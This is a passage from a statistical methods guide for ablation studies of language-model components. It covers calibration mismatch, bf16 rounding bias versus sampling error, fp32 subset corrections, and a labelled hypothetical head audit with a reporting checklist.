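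In the constructed example with prose and code, the mismatch adds 0.016 nats. In the GRASPrune results, it adds 1.14 nats between WikiText-2 and PTB, 0.81 between PTB and C4, and 0.22 between WikiText-2 and C4. The calibration text therefore matters much less for the last pair, but 0.22 nats is still about as large as the matched effects of +0.23 and +0.25.

The effect of a mismatch also depends on the pruning method. Liu and colleagues report the same kind of comparison for FLAP, which scores units by how much their activations vary. The mismatch between WikiText-2 and PTB raised the loss by 0.32 nats, less than a third of the GRASPrune figure, even though FLAP removed half of the model and GRASPrune only a fifth. GRASPrune learns its scores by minimising the loss on the calibration text, which may be why it fits that text more closely.

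A crossed test needs the same number of calibration tokens from every corpus. It also needs separate documents for evaluation, as head selection does. Drawing two calibration samples from each corpus gives two rows per corpus, and the difference between them shows how much of the variation is noise. The extra work is small for mean ablation. Three corpora with two samples each need six sets of means, and testing each set on all three corpora takes 18 ablated evaluations. The three intact evaluations can be reused for all 18.

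Balogh's linear maps were fitted to Wikipedia and did roughly twice as much harm on fiction as on Wikipedia. Fitting a second set of maps to fiction would test why. If the new maps did no more harm on fiction than the original maps did on Wikipedia, the choice of fitting text would explain the gap. If they did as much harm on fiction as the original maps, linear maps would be a worse substitute for these MLPs on fiction than on Wikipedia, whichever text they were fitted to.

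## A study design that separates the three sources of error

Crossing calibration and evaluation texts shows which of the two causes a difference. The same approach works for precision and sample size. The study changes one of them, holds everything else fixed, and measures how far the ablation effect moves. It helps to know beforehand which error is likely to be largest.

### Rounding bias and sampling error in one formula

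Let $B$ be the average rounding error in the ablated run minus the average rounding error in the intact run. Let $e$ be the sampling error, which averages zero. The computed effect is the population effect plus $B + e$, so its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(B+e)^2\right] = B^2 + 2B\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] = B^2 + \frac{D_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_d^2}{N}$$

where $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the design effect. Martínek, Carson and Scheichl (2025), in *Exploiting Inexact Computations in Multilevel Sampling Methods*, prove a bound of the same kind for simulations that combine cheap and accurate models. In their bound, too, larger samples reduce one part of the computational error and leave the other unchanged.

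In a constructed example, the bias is 0.001 nats, the standard deviation is 0.2 nats and the design effect is 6. The squared bias equals the sampling variance at 6 × 0.2²/0.001², or 240,000 tokens, and exceeds it in larger samples. The last column of the table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the population effect.

| Tokens | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Actual coverage |
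|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 93% |
| 240,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 47% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | almost 0% |

More text makes the interval narrower but barely improves the estimate after the first million tokens. Martínek and colleagues choose the precision of their simulations so that computational error adds at most about 5% to the mean squared error from other sources. By that standard, a bias of 0.001 nats in this example is negligible only up to 12,000 tokens.

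If the sampled text differs from the text the claim is about, the difference $G$ between the two population effects is a second bias, and the first term becomes $(B+G)^2$. The two biases can partly cancel, so a small total error is not evidence that either bias is small.

### Why rounding error can differ between domains

A precision check on prose may not apply to code, partly because rounding errors in the logits raise the average loss more when the model is uncertain. The rise is proportional to $1-\sum_v p_v^2$, which is 0.9 when ten tokens are equally likely but only 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01. For bf16 logits between 16 and 32, the loss rises by 0.0006 nats in the first case and 0.00001 in the second. The part of this rise that doesn't cancel when the baseline loss is subtracted from the ablated loss will usually be smaller on highly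 predictable text.

Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, found that rounding changes a model's output much more often in some domains than in others. They tested a method that drafts several tokens at once and checks them with the original model, so in exact arithmetic it should give the same text as ordinary generation. In fp32, the outputs matched on all 1,190 prompts. In bf16, the publicly released version matched on 45%, with rates of 88% for English grammar correction, 54% for mathematics, 36% for code and 12% for stories.

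Responses that diverged had an average perplexity of 1.28, compared with 1.11 for those that matched, and the association held after Koziev and colleagues controlled for domain and response length. When a model is less certain, the logits of its top two tokens tend to be closer, so a rounding error of the same size changes the choice more often. The match rates therefore show that rounding changes responses more often in some domains than in others, but not that the logit errors differ in size.

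Text length is another possible cause. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares bf16 and fp32 gradients in the lowest 12 layers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.48 for text prompts of about 730 tokens and −0.13 for prompts of about 2,260. But gradients are much more sensitive to precision than losses are, and the forward-pass activations differed by only 0.3% to 1.3%.

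Length can matter more directly in models with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) points out that a bf16 state is rounded again at every token, so a bias can accumulate. On identical prompts, five of six such models produced longer reasoning with a bf16 state than with an fp32 one. If a corpus of code has longer documents than a corpus of prose, the effect of either mechanism could be mistaken for an effect of subject matter.

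Rounding errors can also be concentrated in a few documents. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) calculates a sum based on squared gradients for individual texts in both bf16 and fp32, using two sets of model-written continuations of the same 512 prompts. In one set, three or four texts had bf16 values more than ten times their fp32 values, and one was over 1,500 times too large. The other set had no such texts. An apparent difference in rounding error between two domains therefore needs an uncertainty interval, just as an ablation effect does.

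### The order of the steps

1. State the text that the claim is about and the smallest effect that would matter, $m$. Write down the rules for interpreting the result as well. Lu and Ni fixed their predictions and scoring rules before each run, and they report the predictions that failed.

2. Measure the noise floor. Run the intact model normally, then run it again through the ablation code while putting the component's own output back in place. In exact arithmetic the losses would be identical. If they differ by an amount close to $m$, use the same attention code, batch size and GPU type for both runs before continuing.

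3. Run a pilot in every domain to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences and the design effect. Use them to choose the number of documents.

4. Select components on text set aside for that purpose.

5. Measure the selected components on new documents, without changing the ablation operator or the replacement values.

6. Repeat the measurement in fp32 on the same tokens, for all the documents or a random subset.

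7. Report each domain separately, including those where the result is unclear.

The noise floor can depend on details that papers rarely mention. Lu and Ni compared runs of Qwen3-8B by KL divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one set of probabilities to predict text generated from another. When the runs used different kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) or split the model over several processors, the divergence was 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence. Repeated runs with the same kernels were identical to the last bit. Changing only the batch size made almost no difference, unlike in the results of Yuan and colleagues. This discrepancy is a good reason to measure the noise floor on one's own set-up.

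Lu and Ni also give an example of why the fourth and fifth steps need separate text. Their program used calibration sequences to predict the damage from 4-bit storage, then chose which layers to store that way. When it used only eight sequences, the damage on a larger sample was 1.16 to 1.44 times the prediction, because the program favoured layers that happened to look robust on those eight. With 256 sequences, the ratio was about 1.02.

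### Two runs at two precisions

The sixth step produces four losses for every document: intact and ablated, each in bf16 and fp32. The precision gap on document $j$ is its bf16 effect minus its fp32 effect:

$$r_j = \left(\ell_j^{\text{ablated, bf16}} - \ell_j^{\text{intact, bf16}}\right) - \left(\ell_j^{\text{ablated, fp32}} - \ell_j^{\text{intact, fp32}}\right)$$

Any rounding error that the two bf16 runs share cancels. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that rounding made up 75% to 90% of a quantity calculated from bf16 activations, but that comparisons between conditions remained usable because rounding contributed about the same amount to each. Rounding errors may cancel less completely in an ablation, and the average of $r_j$ measures what is left.

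*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) used a two-by-two design of this kind to study another change that should make no difference. While generating text, a language model caches the keys and values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. It can build this cache one token at a time, as in ordinary generation, or in a single pass over a finished text. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in different orders.

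Lorup tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 difficult science questions. The model writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and gives an answer. In the first experiment, the model wrote its own reasoning at each precision, and only one of the 200 prefixes (the text up to the start of the merge) was the same in bf16 and fp32. The cache method changed 49 answers in bf16 and none in fp32, but the model was continuing different texts at the two precisions, so the fp32 prefixes may just have happened to lead to more stable answers.

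Lorup therefore took the 200 prefixes written in bf16 and used them in all four conditions:

| | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that changed with the cache method | 166 | 0 |
| Answers that changed | 49 | 0 |
| Answers that switched between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Correct answers, cache built token by token | 93 | 92 |
| Correct answers, cache built in one go | 95 | 92 |

Holding the prefix fixed ruled out different starting texts as the explanation. It also gave each question a result in all four conditions, which made the comparison paired. The precisions differed by 24.5 percentage points of answers (95% interval 18.5 to 30.5). Repeated runs within each condition were identical, so there was no run-to-run noise.

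Most of this would not have been visible in the accuracy figures, because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Lorup also notes that changing the precision affects both the cache and the text generated from it, so the experiment cannot identify which operation is responsible. All the prefixes came from bf16 runs of a single model, which limits how far the rates generalise.

If an ablation study evaluates answers that the model writes itself, the prefix can differ between conditions, so the precision check should include scoring one saved set of answers in all four conditions. Studies that score existing text already hold the prefix fixed. The settings must also match. Li and colleagues used different configurations for their bf16 study and fp32 audits, so subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of precision.

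### Checking precision on a subset

Running every document in fp32 can be expensive. Suppose all $J$ documents have the same length, and let $x_j$ be the bf16 effect on document $j$. If $S$ is a random subset of $n$ documents that also have fp32 results, the corrected effect is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} x_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S} r_j$$

The first term is precise because it uses every document, and the second removes the average rounding error. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the same type of estimator for model evaluations that combine many cheap automatic scores with a few expensive human ones. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (2013) proposes this type of estimator for single and double precision, with the same random numbers in both runs. It says single precision is adequate for most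 simulations, but warns that rounding errors can grow greatly when one perturbs an input and subtracts the results. Ablation involves the same kind of subtraction.

If $s_x$ and $s_r$ are the standard deviations of $x_j$ and $r_j$ between documents, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_x^2}{J} + \frac{s_r^2}{n}}$$

This ignores the covariance between $x_j$ and $r_j$, which is usually small. A document bootstrap includes the covariance if every resample draws $n$ documents from the subset and $J-n$ from the rest.

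The standard error of $r_j$ is easy to get wrong because it combines four measurements. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes an analysis of four independent measurements that used the mean of their standard errors. The correct formula is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is twice as large when all four are equal. The mistake made an inconclusive result look positive, and Vera Zúñiga withdrew the positive result the same day.

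In an ablation study, even that formula is wrong, because the four losses on a document are strongly correlated. The standard error has to be computed directly from the values of $r_j$.

The subset has to be random, since choosing the shortest documents to save memory could leave out those with the largest rounding errors. It also has to be large enough to include rare cases. If 0.7% of documents account for most of the gap, a subset of 100 has a 50% chance of containing none of them, and a subset of 400 has a 6% chance.

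For a given amount of compute, the number of runs of each kind should be proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the compute per run. Martínek and colleagues also use this rule to allocate their samples. If $s_x$ is 0.027, $s_r$ is 0.008 and fp32 takes three times as long as bf16, the rule gives one fp32 document for about every six in bf16.

### A constructed audit of one head

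The numbers in this audit are hypothetical. A researcher ranks a model's 384 heads on a mixed pilot sample in bf16 and selects the one that appears most helpful. The researcher then tests whether this head helps in prose, code and mathematics, with 0.001 nats as the smallest effect that matters.

The confirmation uses 2,000 new documents of 500 tokens from each domain. The model runs on all of them in bf16 and on a random 400 per domain in fp32 as well. The researcher uses mean ablation, with a separate mean for each domain calculated from documents that appear nowhere else in the study. Both precisions use the same means, calculated once in fp32, because otherwise the measured difference between precisions would include a change in the ablation. Replacing the head's output with an identical copy changes the mean loss by less than 0.0001 nats in every domain.

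With a Bonferroni correction for the three domains, the researcher uses 98.3% intervals, which extend 2.39 standard errors either side of the estimate. The rules, fixed in advance, apply to the interval for the corrected effect:

- The claim survives if the whole interval is above zero.
- The claim reverses if the whole interval is below zero.
- The effect is negligible if the whole interval lies between −0.001 and +0.001, even if it excludes zero.
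- The claim is undecided in every other case.

| Domain | bf16 effect | Precision gap and its SE | Corrected effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | +0.0042 (+0.0030 to +0.0054) | +0.0003 (0.0002) | +0.0039 (+0.0026 to +0.0052) | survives |
| Code | +0.0016 (+0.0004 to +0.0028) | +0.0032 (0.0003) | −0.0016 (−0.0030 to −0.0002) | reverses |
| Mathematics | +0.0017 (+0.0003 to +0.0031) | +0.0009 (0.0004) | +0.0008 (−0.0009 to +0.0025) | undecided |

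In bf16, the head appears to help in all three domains. In prose, the correction is small and the claim survives.

In code, the precision gap is twice as large as the bf16 effect. Removing the head lowers the loss, but rounding adds 0.0032 nats of apparent harm. This could happen if the ablation pushed many logits from the 32–64 range into the 64–128 range, where bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart. Comparing the logits of the two runs would test this.

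The subset design makes the code result clear. With only the 400 fp32 documents, the interval around −0.0016 would run from −0.0043 to +0.0011, leaving the claim undecided. Because the corrected interval ends so close to zero, the researcher should also check whether leaving out any one document changes the conclusion.

On mathematics text, the data are compatible with the head helping, hurting slightly or doing nothing. The effect could be as large as +0.0025 nats, so the data don't show that it is negligible. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.001 nats would require about 5.4 times as many documents at both precisions.

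The corrected effects in prose and code differ by 0.0055 nats, nearly seven standard errors, so the difference is real. The bf16 results had the wrong sign in code, which made the effects appear to differ only in size. An equal mixture of the three domains would also have hidden the reversal in sign, because its average corrected effect is +0.0010 nats (95% interval from +0.0003 to +0.0017).

### When the sign depends on the reference state

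An ablation effect is measured relative to a reference, usually the intact model at the end of training. The checks in the audit all use the same reference, so they cannot show whether ablating the head would have the same effect at an earlier checkpoint or after another component has been removed.

Vera Zúñiga found that this can matter in a study where a Pythia model repeatedly rewrites a ring of tokens, predicting each one from its neighbours. Two copies of the ring start out differing in one token and use the same random numbers. The outcome is "ignition", the probability that the difference spreads.

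At the final checkpoint, ablating an early block of attention layers lowered ignition from 0.977 to 0.181. Also ablating any one of five other attention layers raised it again, and all five increases were significant after a Bonferroni correction. From this checkpoint alone, one might conclude that removing more of a damaged network increases ignition.

Measurements at five checkpoints contradicted that conclusion. At the final checkpoint, ablating either of two additional layers after the first ablation had raised ignition. At an earlier checkpoint, where ignition after the first ablation was 0.581, ablating one of these layers lowered it to 0.397, while ablating the other raised it to 0.781.

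For one of these layers, ignition after the second ablation rose by only 0.57 for each unit of ignition before it. If that relationship is a straight line, the effect of the second ablation is

$$(c + 0.57\,x) - x = c - 0.43\,x$$

where $x$ is ignition before the second ablation and $c$ is a constant. The effect is positive when $x$ is small and negative when it is large. Random error in $x$ would also pull the slope below 1, but to explain a slope of 0.57 by itself, it would have to make up 43% of the variance in $x$.

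The study shows that a highly significant ablation result can fail to hold at another stage of the same model's training. It does not establish how often the sign of a loss effect depends on the checkpoint, because ignition is not a loss and the ring is very different from scoring ordinary text. Where intermediate checkpoints are available, it is reasonable to repeat the confirmation on two or three of them before describing an effect as a property of the component.

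### Minimum reporting table

The right-hand column gives the entries for the constructed audit.

| Item | What to report | Constructed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Model, checkpoint and anything already removed | Intact model, final checkpoint |
| Claim | Target text and smallest effect of interest, both fixed in advance | Prose, code and mathematics; 0.001 nats |
| Selection | Number of components tested, and the text used to choose | 384 heads; mixed pilot sample |
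| Ablation | Operator, and source of the replacement values | Mean ablation; separate documents from each domain |
| Evaluation text | Documents, tokens per document, and token or document weighting | 2,000 per domain, 500 tokens each; the weightings are identical |
| Arithmetic | Formats of the weights, arithmetic and loss average; whether TF32 is on | bf16 weights and arithmetic with an fp32 average; fp32 check with TF32 off |
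| Execution | GPU type and number, software versions, batch size and attention code | The same for intact and ablated runs |
| Noise floor | Change in loss when the component's own output goes back in | Below 0.0001 nats |
| Precision gap | Mean bf16 effect minus fp32 effect, its standard error and the number of documents | +0.0003, +0.0032 and +0.0009 nats; 400 documents per domain |
| Effect | Estimate and document interval for each domain | +0.0039, −0.0016 and +0.0008 nats, with 98.3% intervals |
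| Verdict | The rule and its result for each domain | Survives, reverses, undecided |
| Other checkpoints | Results, or a statement that there are none | None |
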